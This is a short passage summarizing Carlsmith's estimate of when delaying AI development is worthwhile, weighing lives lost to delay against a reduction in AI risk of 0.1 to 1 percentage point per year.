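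Delay also does harm if safe superintelligence would prevent deaths from disease and other disasters. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay could easily achieve this, but he doubts that countries could hold back AI for decades.
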